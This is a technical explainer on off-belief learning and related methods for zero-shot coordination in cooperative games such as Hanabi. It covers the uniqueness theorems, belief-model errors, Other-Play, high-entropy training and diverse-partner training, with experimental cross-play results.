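
The uniqueness of OBL's policy depends on players taking turns. Suppose two players each press one of two buttons at the same moment and earn 1 point if they match. There are no earlier actions to interpret, so OBL is identical to self-play and may settle on either button.

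Hu and colleagues get around this by putting simultaneous moves in an order and hiding each one until all players have moved. The player who moves second then assumes that the first followed π₀. This makes the answer unique again, but it may depend on the order. In this example, Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and both receive the points shown:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | 10 | 0 |
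| **Alice: bottom** | 4 | 9 |

Suppose the base policy is random and T is close to 0. If Bob moves second, he expects an average of 7 from left and 4.5 from right, so he picks left. Alice can predict this and picks top, for 10 points. If Alice moves second, she expects 5 from top and 6.5 from bottom, so she picks bottom. Bob then picks right, for 9 points.

Either order works well if both designers use it. But an Alice trained with Bob moving second would pick top, while a Bob trained with Alice moving second would pick right, and together they would earn nothing. Designers therefore have to agree on the order of moves in advance, along with π₀ and T.

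Ordering the moves does not always lead to coordination, either. In the game with two matching buttons, the second player thinks the first pressed at random, so both buttons look equally good and the softmax picks each half the time. The first player then has no reason to prefer either button, so the solution is unique but poor, with the pair matching only half the time.

### The leak through legal moves

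Theorem 4 requires a base policy that ignores private information. A random player in Hanabi doesn't quite do that, because the hints it can legally give depend on the other player's hand. Even a random hint therefore reveals a little more than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* notes this leak in both its own measure and OBL.

Suppose you hold four 1s, one in each colour except green, and you know this. You draw a fifth card, and your partner tells you it is green. You can see no other green cards, so the grounded probability that yours is a 1 is 3/10.

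If the card is a 1, your partner had six legal hints, the five colours and the rank 1. If it is any other green card, your partner could also have hinted its rank, making seven. A partner who picks a legal hint at random therefore says "green" with probability 1/6 for a 1 and 1/7 for any other green card, so the hint is 7/6 times as likely for a 1. Putting r = 7/6 into the earlier formula, 3r / (3r + 7), gives a probability of 1/3 that the card is a 1, instead of 3/10.

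The leak is smaller when the partner also plays and discards at random. With five plays and five discards available, the hint "green" is one of 16 legal moves if the card is a 1 and one of 17 if it is not, so the probability of a 1 is about 31.3%. A random discard would also leak information about your hand, because its probability depends on how many hints were legal.

The belief model learns from games with exactly these probabilities, so an accurate model reproduces the leak. First-level OBL in Hanabi therefore trains a policy on beliefs that are very close to the grounded ones but not identical. The effect is small in practice. In *The Convention Gap*, random legal hinters shifted the measure by about half a percentage point at most.

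*The Convention Gap* also describes a random hinter without this leak. It picks one of the receiver's cards at random and names its colour or its rank with equal probability. In the example above, "green" has a probability of 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, whatever the rank of the green card. In general, the probability of a hint depends only on how many cards it touches, which the receiver sees anyway. A base policy that hinted this way would avoid the leak, provided that its decision whether to hint did not depend on the receiver's hand.

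### Approximation error

The uniqueness theorem applies when the belief and the action values are calculated exactly, but the scalable algorithm approximates them with two neural networks. Each Hanabi training run has its own pair of networks. Hu and colleagues suggest that noise in this training explains why their first-level agents scored very slightly lower with agents from other runs than with their own training partners.

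The algorithm also uses a max instead of a softmax in its loss, so the learning target uses the value of the single best action. This corresponds to a temperature of 0. When two actions are almost equally good, small errors in the networks can determine which one the policy learns to choose in a given run. A higher temperature would reduce the effect of these errors, but the agents would also make more random mistakes.

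A more serious error comes from the belief model. It is trained on random games, which usually end early with a score near zero, but is then applied to the games of a policy that scores about 20 points. Many of the histories in these games are longer than any in the training data and look quite different, a problem known as covariate shift. A network that is very accurate on inputs like its training data can be unreliable on others, and here the learning targets depend on its predictions.

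Training the belief model on games played by the better policy, π₁, would defeat the purpose, because the model would learn how π₁ chooses its hints and the hands it draws would reflect those choices. OBL needs a model that can handle new histories while still assuming that π₀ produced them. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) trained belief models on games by several policies and tested them on policies that were not in the training data. Its goal was different from OBL's, since those models are meant to infer a new partner's cards from how that partner actually plays.

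### Off-Team Learning

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, proposed a way to train such a model. In their method, off-team belief learning, the improving policy plays the real game, and the belief model learns from fictitious games that branch off it:

1. At each step of the real game, the current belief model draws a fictitious hand for the history so far.
2. In the fictitious game, the base policy makes the next move.
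3. The resulting observations, paired with the fictitious hand, become a training example for the belief model.
4. The real game moves on with an action from the improving policy, and the process repeats.

If the model is accurate at one step, the fictitious hand has the right probability under the base policy. The next move in the fictitious game also comes from the base policy, so the new example shows what that policy's moves imply about the hidden cards. But the histories are mostly ones that the improving policy reaches, so the method reweights the model's training towards the histories where OBL will use it.

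Each belief builds on the one before, so errors can carry over from step to step. The method also requires training the belief model and the next policy at the same time, regularly updating the copy of each that the other uses. In the experiments, half of the games for the belief model used the new procedure and half used the ordinary one.

Cui and colleagues tested this in a version of Hanabi designed to make the problem worse. Teams had two lives instead of three, so that weak teams' games ended even earlier and differed more from those of strong teams. The usual code draws several hands and rejects any that contradict public information, such as a hand with a red card in a position that a hint has marked as green. In one condition, the researchers also removed this check, so the program drew a single hand and used it even if it was impossible, which corrupted the fictitious game.

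Without the check, the ordinary belief model produced a possible hand at only about 83% of steps during first-level training. The new model did so at more than 99.5% of steps, with or without the check. The table shows average cross-play scores over five training runs. Level 1 uses the random policy as its base, and each later level uses the level before it.

| Level | Ordinary beliefs, with check | Off-team beliefs, with check | Ordinary beliefs, no check | Off-team beliefs, no check |
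|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

The drop to 16.71 shows how much a bad belief model can hurt performance. It occurs at level 1, where the base policy and the trained policy differ most. With the check in place, the new method gained 0.5 to 0.9 points. But the share of possible hands is only a rough measure of the model's accuracy, because a possible hand can still be unlikely.

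The policy network has a similar weakness: it trains on games between copies of itself and may be unreliable in positions that only a different partner would lead to. Cui and colleagues' second method, off-team off-belief learning, adds games with other partners to the policy's training. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would pick up these partners' conventions, but OBL's fictitious hands prevent this because the agent interprets every partner's past moves as those of the base policy.

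The researchers tried this in standard three-life Hanabi, where each policy trained with itself and with partners from the levels directly below and above its own. The improvement was much smaller than in the two-life game. Average cross-play scores at level 1 were 21.50 for ordinary OBL, 21.31 with the wider range of partners, and 21.61 when the belief model also trained on the wider range of games. At level 5 they were 23.99, 24.24 and 24.30. Ordinary OBL stopped improving after level 3, which Cui and colleagues attribute to overfitting, while the other two versions kept improving slightly.

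A further experiment prepared agents for a particular partner. The researchers took 3,200 recorded games by that partner and used them for half of the policy's training games. The comparison was with an ordinary fourth-level OBL agent:

| Partner | Ordinary OBL | With the partner's games in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, which relies on rank hints | 14.47 ± 0.67 | 15.66 ± 0.56 |
| Clone Bot, a human proxy trained on records of human games | 16.19 ± 0.21 | 16.64 ± 0.20 |

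The ± values are standard errors, and both gains are only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so they could plausibly be due to chance. Fatal mistakes changed more, with the trained agent causing the loss of the team's last life about 25% less often with Rank Bot and 29% less often with Clone Bot. Each agent had trained on thousands of its partner's games, so the partner was not completely unfamiliar. Training on one partner's games did little for play with the other. The agent trained for Clone Bot scored 14.33 with Rank Bot, about the same as ordinary OBL.

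Cui and colleagues describe both methods as heuristics that do not converge to the exact solution. Their belief training also assumes that the base policy behaves sensibly on the new histories. This assumption is not a problem at level 1, where the base policy is random and needs no training. At higher levels the base policy is a neural network too, and its moves in unfamiliar positions may be as unreliable as the belief model's predictions.

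## Adding conventions back one level at a time

A policy from off-belief learning can serve as the base policy for another round of training. The first round starts from a random base policy and produces a grounded policy, level 1. In the second round, every player interprets past moves as if level 1 had made them and expects future moves from level 2, the policy now in training. Level 2 then becomes the base policy for level 3, and so on. Each round needs its own belief model, trained on games played by the level below. Hu and colleagues saved time by starting each new belief model and policy from the previous level's weights.

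A random player's hint reveals only its literal content. A level-1 player chooses hints to help her partner, so her choice is also evidence about the cards, and a level-2 player can use that evidence.

### How "green" comes to mean "play it"

Suppose the green stack is empty, the other four stacks have their 1s, and you can see no other 1s or green cards. You hold a green 1, and none of your other cards is green or a 1. Your partner wants you to play the green 1, and she can name either its colour or its rank first. The grounded probability that the card is playable is 3/10 after "green" and 3/11 after "1", since three of the eleven unaccounted-for 1s are green.

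Level-1 agents tend to prefer the hint with the higher grounded probability, so your partner would probably say "green" here. She would have much less reason to say it about a green 4, which nobody can play for a long time. The hint therefore carries extra information, but no level-1 player uses it.

The next table shows this hint at four levels. As before, r is the probability that the hint giver says "green" for a 1, divided by the probability that they say it for any other green card. The chance that the card is a 1 is 3r / (3r + 7). The values of r above 1 are invented for illustration.

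| Level of the listener | Assumed hint giver | r | Listener's belief that the card is a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random player | 1 | 30% |
| 2 | Level 1 | 4 | 63% |
| 3 | Level 2 | 20 | 90% |
| 4 | Level 3 | 100 | 98% |

A level-1 listener would usually wait for a second hint. A level-2 listener, who sees a 63% chance that the card is playable, may well play it immediately if the team has lives to spare. A level-2 hint giver therefore has a strong reason to say "green" for a 1 and to avoid saying it for a card that would fail. The level-3 belief model learns from games in which players hint this way, so it treats "green" as even stronger evidence that the card is playable.

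The trained agents moved in this direction. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* reports that cards played right after a colour hint rose from 18.1% of all plays at level 1 to 40.4% at level 5.

A level 2 player can also learn from what a partner doesn't do. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, she probably knows a reason not to make it. Later levels can build on such inferences. Hu and colleagues give the example of a player who doesn't play a card that both partners believe is playable, which could signal that something else is more urgent.

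### Where the claim of non-arbitrariness holds

The rule "a colour hint means play" is a convention, but it isn't arbitrary in the way the light code is, because it comes from what is useful to a grounded player under the rules of Hanabi. A convention like "a red hint means discard your first card" has no such basis. The uniqueness theorem supports this formally. It applies to every round, so designers who also agree on the number of levels should all arrive at the same conventions.

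All of this depends on the base policy the hierarchy starts from. Any base policy that ignores private information and gives every action some probability leads to the same level 1, but a small change to the pet game shows that one that uses private information may lead to a different level 1.

Suppose the base-policy Alice bails 25% of the time and removes the barrier 25% of the time. When the pet is a dog, she turns the light on 30% of the time and leaves it off 20% of the time, and for a cat these two figures are swapped. If Bob sees the light on, his belief that the pet is a dog is therefore 60%. Guessing "dog" is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, more than the 0.5 for bailing, so he guesses. A level-1 Alice expects this and, with T close to 0, turns the light on for every dog and leaves it off for every cat. One round of off-belief learning has turned a 60/40 habit into a perfect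 code. With the opposite habit, she would have learned to turn the light on for cats instead.

The uniqueness theorem still holds here, so all designers who start from this base policy end up with the same code. But that code is as arbitrary as the habit it came from. Starting from random play avoids this because random play contains no such habits.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 2 in *Off-Belief Learning* concerns the score of a team whose members all play the same policy. Let J(π) be that team's expected total reward, and let t_max be the largest possible number of moves in a game. Then

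J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max · T/e

so each new level can score at most t_max · T/e less than the one before, and this loss vanishes as T approaches 0.

This follows from comparing a team that plays π₀ up to some move and π₁ from then on with a team that switches one move earlier. Before the earlier switch, everyone has played π₀, so the belief behind π₁'s choice is correct, and the best action under it is at least as good as what π₀ would have done. The only loss comes from the softmax, which sometimes picks a worse action. Repeating this step moves the switch back to the first move, so π₁ plays the whole game.

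Hu and colleagues padded their recorded Hanabi games to 80 moves. With t_max = 80 and T = 0.01, the published bound allows a drop of 80 × 0.01 / 2.718, or about 0.29 points per level. The corrected bound of T · ln N per move allows a drop of 2.4 points per level for N = 20 legal actions. Reducing that to below 0.3 requires a temperature of about 0.001.

Theorem 3 applies when further rounds no longer change the policy. Such a fixed point π is an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium, with ε = t_max · T/e (or again t_max · T · ln N to be safe). From any point in the game, no player could gain more than ε by switching to another strategy while the others keep to π. At a fixed point, the policy players assume for the past is the one everyone follows, so their beliefs are correct. A level-1 policy has no such guarantee in general, since in Hanabi one player could gain by learning from the other's choice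 of hints.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds will reach a fixed point, or that a fixed point will score well. In the pet game, level 1 is already a fixed point. Alice uses the light equally rarely for cats and dogs, so Bob can infer nothing about the pet from it at level 2, and the level 2 policy is identical to the level 1 policy. The team earns about 5 points at every level, though the players could earn 10 if they changed their policies together. Neither can improve the score alone. Alice gains nothing by using the light as a signal because Bob bails when he sees only the light, and Bob gains nothing by guessing because Alice uses the light the same way for both pets.

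Neither theorem covers a partner trained by another method. Theorem 2 compares teams in which everyone plays the same policy, so adding a level can raise the team's own score and still make its agents play worse with an unfamiliar partner. This happened in the tests by Hu and colleagues, where agents paired with a partner that relied on rank hints played best at level 2 and got worse at levels 3 and 4.

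### Cognitive hierarchies and k-level reasoning

The levels in off-belief learning come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. In k-level reasoning, a level-k player gives the best response to partners at level k − 1, while in a cognitive hierarchy the player responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Experiments with these models typically find that people reason one to three steps deep.

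These hierarchies also usually begin with a random policy, so a level-1 player interprets past moves in the same grounded way as in off-belief learning. But she also expects her partner to keep playing at random, so she has no reason to inform him, even with a grounded signal. A player at level 2 or above expects a more capable partner but no longer interprets his past moves as random. Grounded signalling requires both a grounded reading of the past and a capable partner in the future, and no level combines them.

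Working through k-level reasoning by hand suggests why cognitive hierarchies never learned to remove the barrier in the pet game. The level-1 Alice bails, but the level-1 Bob learns to name a pet he can see, because his random partner sometimes removes the barrier. A level-2 Alice should therefore remove it for him and earn 5.

The problem arises with the level-2 Bob, who trains with the level-1 Alice. She always bails, so he never gets a turn, and his responses to the light and even to a visible pet stay as they were when his network was initialized. If he happens to guess "dog" when the light is on, the level-3 Alice will learn to exploit that, and another run will produce a different code. In a cognitive hierarchy, Bob still gets some practice with random partners, so this can only be part of the explanation.

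Random partners are an even poorer starting point in Hanabi. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* reports that level-1 agents averaged 0.03 points with the random partner they were trained to play with, because the team soon loses all its lives when a partner plays at random. With the better of the paper's two training methods, pairs of level-1 agents averaged about 4 points, compared with almost 21 for level 1 of off-belief learning.

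### Training all the levels at once

The same paper found that k-level reasoning works much better when all levels train at the same time. In the usual sequential method, each level trains for 24 hours against a finished copy of the level below. In the synchronous method, all five levels train in parallel for 24 hours in total. Every 50 updates, each level sends its current network to a central server and fetches the latest version of its partner.

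The researchers trained five hierarchies with each method:

| Two-player Hanabi, level 5 | Sequential | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Score with level 4 from the same run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Score with level 4 from other runs | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| Games lost on lives, level 4 from the same run | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Games lost on lives, level 4 from other runs | 19.8% | 0.6% |
| Score with level 5 from other runs | 17.17 | 22.14 |

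The 19.8% figure has an uncertainty of ±18 points, so most of the failures probably came from a few pairings. In more than 90% of the fatal plays, the agent's network assigned a positive value to the play and negative values to the safe alternatives, discarding and hinting. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent was in positions unlike those it had trained on.

The researchers argue that a changing partner helps because it leads the agent into a wider range of positions and makes the partner's actions less informative. All the networks start out close to random and become more predictable as they learn, so during training an agent meets many versions of its partner that use hints differently. To check whether this makes the partner's actions less informative, the researchers trained one belief model on the final level-1 policy and another on snapshots from that policy's training.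 The loss was 1.58 for the final policy and 1.70 for the snapshots, so the hidden cards were harder to predict from the mixture. An agent that can infer less from its partner's actions has to rely more on grounded information.

The researchers also trained an agent alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all its levels. About 37% of its games were with level 5, another 37% with level 4, and the rest with lower levels. Its cross-play score was 23.29, close to the 23.76 of fourth-level off-belief learning. A synchronous cognitive hierarchy scored lower, at 21.42. Nearly three quarters of the partners for its top level came from levels 1 and 2, whose hints are less reliable.

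The k-level method is simpler because it never places the game in a fictitious state. But its resistance to arbitrary codes comes from the noise of training, and there is no equivalent of the uniqueness theorem for networks that all change at once.

### A parallel in the study of language

Hu and colleagues compare their hierarchy with Rational Speech Acts, a framework that models how people communicate more than their words mean. The framework starts with a literal listener, who uses only the literal meaning of a word. A pragmatic speaker chooses words that will help this listener, and a pragmatic listener works out what such a speaker probably meant.

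If a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, a literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 1/2. Suppose a speaker chooses between true words in proportion to how likely each is to lead this listener to the right object. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally likely to work, so she says "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "blue" a third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

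The literal listener interprets words the way a level-1 agent interprets hints. The pragmatic speaker resembles a level-1 agent choosing a hint, and the pragmatic listener corresponds to a level-2 agent. The light in the pet game would also stay meaningless in this framework, because "on" has no literal meaning that fits one pet better than the other.

Rational Speech Acts mostly deals with simple exchanges between a speaker and a listener. In Hanabi, a move can both change the game and send a message, and players have to plan many moves ahead.

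### How many levels to use

Additional levels let players convey more with each hint, but the listener's inferences are accurate only if it is right about how its partner chooses hints. In the table for the green hint, a level-4 listener believes there is a 98% chance that the card is playable. If the hint comes from a level-1 partner, the true chance is 63%, so the play fails 37% of the time instead of 2%. The error can be much larger if the partner follows different conventions.

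Training noise also grows from level to level. In theory the light in the pet game stays uninformative at every level, but Hu and colleagues' separate runs diverged. According to the exact formulas, at T = 1 a level-1 Alice turns the light on in about 0.8% of games, or around 800 in 100,000. Among those 800 games, the share with dogs will typically differ from its expected value by nearly two percentage points, which is enough to make runs diverge.

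Suppose that in one run, level 2 learns from such a sample that the light means "dog" with 51% probability instead of 50%. Bob will then guess "dog" slightly more often than "cat", and the level-2 Alice will turn the light on almost nine times as often for dogs as for cats. At level 3, the light therefore means "dog" with about 90% probability, and Alice uses it for nearly every dog. A run that started from 49% would end up with the opposite code. A higher temperature makes the light more common in training and slows the growth of such errors, but also causes more mistakes in play.

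Hanabi agents showed a milder version of this. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, ordinary off-belief learning stopped improving after level 3, and the gap between self-play and cross-play grew from 0.41% of the self-play score at level 3 to 1.28% at level 5. Agents that had also trained with partners from neighbouring levels kept this gap at about 0.2% or less. A widening gap is therefore a practical sign that further levels are adding noise.

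These runs all used the same code with different seeds, whereas designers working separately would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play, another method for avoiding arbitrary conventions. They paired agents from 11 versions of the code in a game called Yokai and found almost the same average score within versions (4.89) as between them (4.85). They leave the question open for off-belief learning, where the effect of a small difference in the code could grow with each level.

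Most of the benefit with human partners may come by level 2. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* compared how much agents and experienced online players relied on conventions in different situations. For the conventions that both groups used, the agents' average difference from the human players fell from 15.9 percentage points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. Level 5 agents were not significantly closer to the human players than level 2 agents.

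Adding more levels would not necessarily produce the missing conventions either. The human players often used a hint about one card to tell a partner to play a different one, and the agents did not learn to do this at any level. The researchers suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express such hints. The starting point does seem to make them harder to learn, because a level-1 player tends to hint playable cards directly, so level 2 has reason to think that a card left unhinted is less likely to be playable. The human convention requires the opposite inference, and players in that online community learn it from published guides.

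## Other ways to avoid arbitrary conventions

Off-belief learning controls what agents infer from past moves. Other methods instead change the labels that agents see in training, how randomly they act, which partners they play with, or the human examples they start from. Each method requires different information from the designer and leaves different conventions in place.

### Other-Play

Many arbitrary conventions depend on a symmetry, which is a way of renaming parts of a game without changing its rules or rewards. Swapping "red" and "blue" everywhere in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged, so the rules give two designers no reason to prefer red over blue as the signal for "play your newest card".

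Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, stops agents from relying on such choices. At the start of every training game, each agent gets its own random renaming of the colours, which applies to the cards it sees and to the hints it gives. A hint that one network registers as red may reach the partner's network as green. The agents learn to maximise

J_OP(π) = average over φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

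where Φ is the set of symmetries and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the renaming φ. Hanabi's colours allow 120 renamings. A code in which only red means "play" gets through intact in one game out of five, so it no longer pays.

The paper's first example is a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever at the same moment and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. But which one they pull depends on the random seed, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11.

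Under Other-Play, the nine levers are interchangeable. Suppose a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p. Whatever it prefers among the other nine, the random renaming spreads the partner's remaining probability evenly over them, so each gets (1 − p)/9. The expected score is

J_OP = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The expected payoff is 0.9 when both players always pull the 0.9 lever (p = 1), about 0.11 when they never do (p = 0), and below 0.9 for every value in between. The best policy is therefore to always pull that lever, and the same would hold for any unique lever worth more than 1/9 of a point. In experiments with 30 seeds, agents trained with Other-Play settled on the 0.9 lever and coordinated with agents from other runs.

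A learner can still get stuck avoiding the 0.9 lever. That lever is the better choice only if the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time, and a partner who picks at random pulls it 10% of the time.

Designers can add Other-Play to almost any self-play algorithm if they know the game's symmetries. When Hu and colleagues added it to their Hanabi agents, the average score with partners from other training runs rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed close to 24. Training the networks instead to predict whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard raised the average to 17.65, and the two changes together raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on grounded information.

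### Conventions that Other-Play leaves

A pair might use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't affect this convention, so the partner still understands it and training doesn't discourage it. Hu and colleagues found this convention in the agent that coordinated worst with their best Other-Play agent.

Codes based on rank also remain possible. The ranks in Hanabi aren't interchangeable, because each colour has three 1s but only one 5, and the 1s have to be played first. Agents from one training run could use the hint "1" to mean "play your newest card", while agents from another could use it to mean "discard your oldest card", and renaming the colours would not expose the difference.

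Players who know every symmetry of a game may still fail to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds, in which each player sees what the other pulled in the first round. If the players match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. But they won't match if one repeats and the other switches, and swapping the names of the levers does not favour either repeating or switching.

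A third lever solves this, as *Expected Return Symmetries* explains. After a match, repeating is the only safe choice, because there are two other levers to switch to. After a mismatch, exactly one lever is unused, and both players can move to it. At 1 point per match, this policy averages 4/3 points. Off-belief learning treats the partner's simultaneous choice as random, so its agents would pick at random in both rounds and average 2/3 of a point.

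Yokai may be another game where several conventions survive. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play worked equally well within and between versions of the code, but cross-play scores tended to fall into clusters, as they would if agents had learned a few different conventions. The Other-Play result applies only to competent agents, because the researchers had discarded 11 of their original 22 versions for weak self-play.

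### Building in and discovering symmetries

A network can respect symmetries by design. It is called equivariant if renaming its input renames its output in the same way. A designer can also make a trained policy equivariant by averaging its action probabilities over all renamings.

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, such averaging barely raised the median cross-play score of ordinary self-play agents in Hanabi, from 0.12 to 0.14. It helped agents already trained with Other-Play a little, from 8.14 to 8.70. Averaging can remove a colour code from a policy without giving it a better way to play.

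The paper mainly proposes searching for a wider class of transformations, called expected return symmetries. These turn any policy with the best possible self-play score into another such policy, even if they change the game itself. For example, suppose two players earn 1 point for choosing the same one of two actions, but the point arrives immediately for the first action and one step later for the second. Swapping the actions changes when the point arrives, so it is not a symmetry of the game. But it doesn't change the total reward, so it is an expected return symmetry, and separately trained pairs may settle on either action.

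Agents can learn these transformations without being told any symmetries. In the Hanabi experiment, each simulated designer first trained six self-play policies. For each of 64 random swaps of two actions, a network then learned how to rename the observations so that the six policies still scored well. The designer kept the 11 best transformations and used them for Other-Play. The base algorithm was independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent updates its own policy. Each row covers five designers:

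| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| IPPO with Other-Play, 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| IPPO with Other-Play, 11 learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned transformations probably helped because they can also swap signals that aren't interchangeable under the rules, such as a colour hint and a rank hint. The agent then has to cope with partners whose conventions differ in more than colour. But the base algorithm also matters a lot, since Other-Play with the known symmetries reached 22.07 in the 2020 paper.

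The method did much worse in the cooking game introduced by *OvercookedV2* (2025), where cooks prepare dishes together but don't all have the same information. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents got worse at playing with the partners they trained with.

*Expected Return Symmetries* also reports that success depends heavily on the policies used to find the transformations. Every transformation is a one-to-one renaming of actions and observations, so the method still can't choose between "repeat" and "switch" in the game with two levers.

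### Training with more randomness

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a much simpler change can have a similar effect. Many learning algorithms give a policy a small bonus for being unpredictable, to keep it exploring. They measure unpredictability by entropy, −Σ p·log p, which is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A coefficient α scales the bonus.

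Training stops changing the policy when each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected reward. This is the same softmax as in off-belief learning, with α as the temperature. When α is high, a difference in reward changes the probabilities only slightly. In the pet game, if Alice switches the light on a little more often for dogs, Bob starts guessing "dog" only a little more often. This gives Alice too little extra reward to sustain her bias, so the feedback loop that creates codes in self-play dies out.

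The paper proves that, for every Dec-POMDP, training has only one resting point when α is above a certain threshold. Training reaches this point from any starting point, and the resulting policy treats interchangeable labels alike, even if the designer doesn't know the symmetries. The proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities rather than a neural network, and that updates are exact and infinitely small. In an earlier version, the researchers also claimed that ordinary noisy training converges, but they found an error in that part and now present the claim as a conjecture.

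A very random policy scores badly, so after training the agents always take their most probable action. Forkel and colleagues call this greedification. With it, an otherwise fairly standard version of IPPO did extremely well in Hanabi. The table shows cross-play scores from four runs per setting, or five runs in the games with five players:

| Players | IPPO, α = 0.01 | IPPO, higher α | IPPO, higher α, network design from off-belief learning | Off-belief learning |
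|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.46 | 24.30 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.55 | 24.47 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.30 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.59 | not tested |

The higher value of α was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. Off-belief learning ran to level 6 with two players and level 4 with three. Self-play scores were above 23 in every case, so the low cross-play scores at α = 0.01 came from incompatible conventions, not weak play.

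The lead over off-belief learning is small, about 0.15 points with two players. The standard errors are around 0.02, but they treat all pairings among the four runs as independent, which the paper says is not quite correct. The difference in running time is larger. A two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics card with IPPO and more than 240 hours with six levels of off-belief learning.

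### When high entropy fails

Once training has converged, all the agents still act partly at random, and each has learned to expect this of its partner. High-entropy training therefore favours moves that work even if the partner is unreliable. When the entropy coefficient α is very high, greedification picks the move that does best if everyone acts at random afterwards.

Forkel and colleagues show the problem in a version of the pet game where bailing earns 1 point for either player. When removing the barrier deducts 3 points, values of α between 8.1 and 8.5 lead to the right policy. By the softmax formula, at α = 8.3, Bob names the pet correctly about 70% of the time when he sees it, names it incorrectly 6% of the time and otherwise bails. The team's expected score is then about 6.6 points, or 3.6 after the deduction, so Alice prefers removing the barrier to bailing.

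If removing the barrier subtracts 8 points, the same calculation gives −1.4, so Alice bails for 1 point, although she could have earned 2 with a reliable Bob. In the experiments too, Alice had already switched to bailing by the time α was high enough to prevent codes. Off-belief learning would find the better solution, because its Alice expects Bob to play well from then on.

High entropy should also fail in the lever game. If the partner pulls each lever one time in ten, a 1-point lever has an expected score of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. Training then favours the nine interchangeable levers, and the agents match about one time in nine after greedification. Off-belief learning fails for the same reason, and only Other-Play solves this game. Forkel and colleagues give a similar example with three actions, where matching on either of the first two scores 3 points and matching on the third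 scores 2. High entropy leads to an average of 1.5 points, although always choosing the third would score 2.

In other games, the threshold may be too high for the agents to learn anything useful. In Yokai, for example, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when both were very poor. The threshold also depends on the network. In Hanabi, networks without memory needed a much higher α than those with memory, perhaps because without memory they can communicate well only through very specialised conventions.

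### What this means for off-belief learning

High cross-play scores in Hanabi used to be a strong argument for off-belief learning, but the argument is weaker now that a standard algorithm matches those scores with one setting changed. Some earlier comparisons may also have made the standard algorithms look worse than they are. *OvercookedV2* trained its baselines with α between 0.01 and 0.04 in two of its kitchens. In the original Overcooked, which has no hidden information, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play scores could keep rising up to α = 0.5. It is not yet known whether OvercookedV2 would show the same improvement.

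Unlike high entropy, off-belief learning limits what a listener can infer from a partner's choices at the first level, and it lets the designer decide how many levels of convention to add. The entropy theorem guarantees only that separate runs end up with the same symmetric policy. That policy could contain a code that every run learns but no outsider knows, like the rank hints that the Rainbow runs shared.

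The shared policy also depends on α. Agents trained with different values of α were almost perfectly compatible only when both values were high and close together, so designers have to agree on α, much as users of off-belief learning have to agree on the base policy and temperature.

### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to accept that partners will have different conventions and train an agent to cope with many of them. Trajectory diversity, or TrajeDi, trains a population of n policies together with one more agent, the best response, which learns to play well with all of them. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the loss as

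L = −[ J(BR) + α · JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σᵢ ( J_XP(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ) ) ]

Here BR is the best response, and α weights diversity, not entropy. The two J terms are self-play scores, which keep every agent competent, and J_XP is the best response's score with each member of the population. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the policies' courses of play differ. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) explains that this term encourages the population to cover many courses of play while keeping individual policies from overlapping.

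Agents can play differently and still follow the same convention. For example, two cooks can take many routes through a kitchen while dividing the work in the same way. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) criticises measures like JSD for counting such trivial variations as diversity. The choice of measure may matter less than the rest of the method. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) tested its own training method with TrajeDi's measure and with a simpler one. The two versions performed similarly, and both outperformed TrajeDi.

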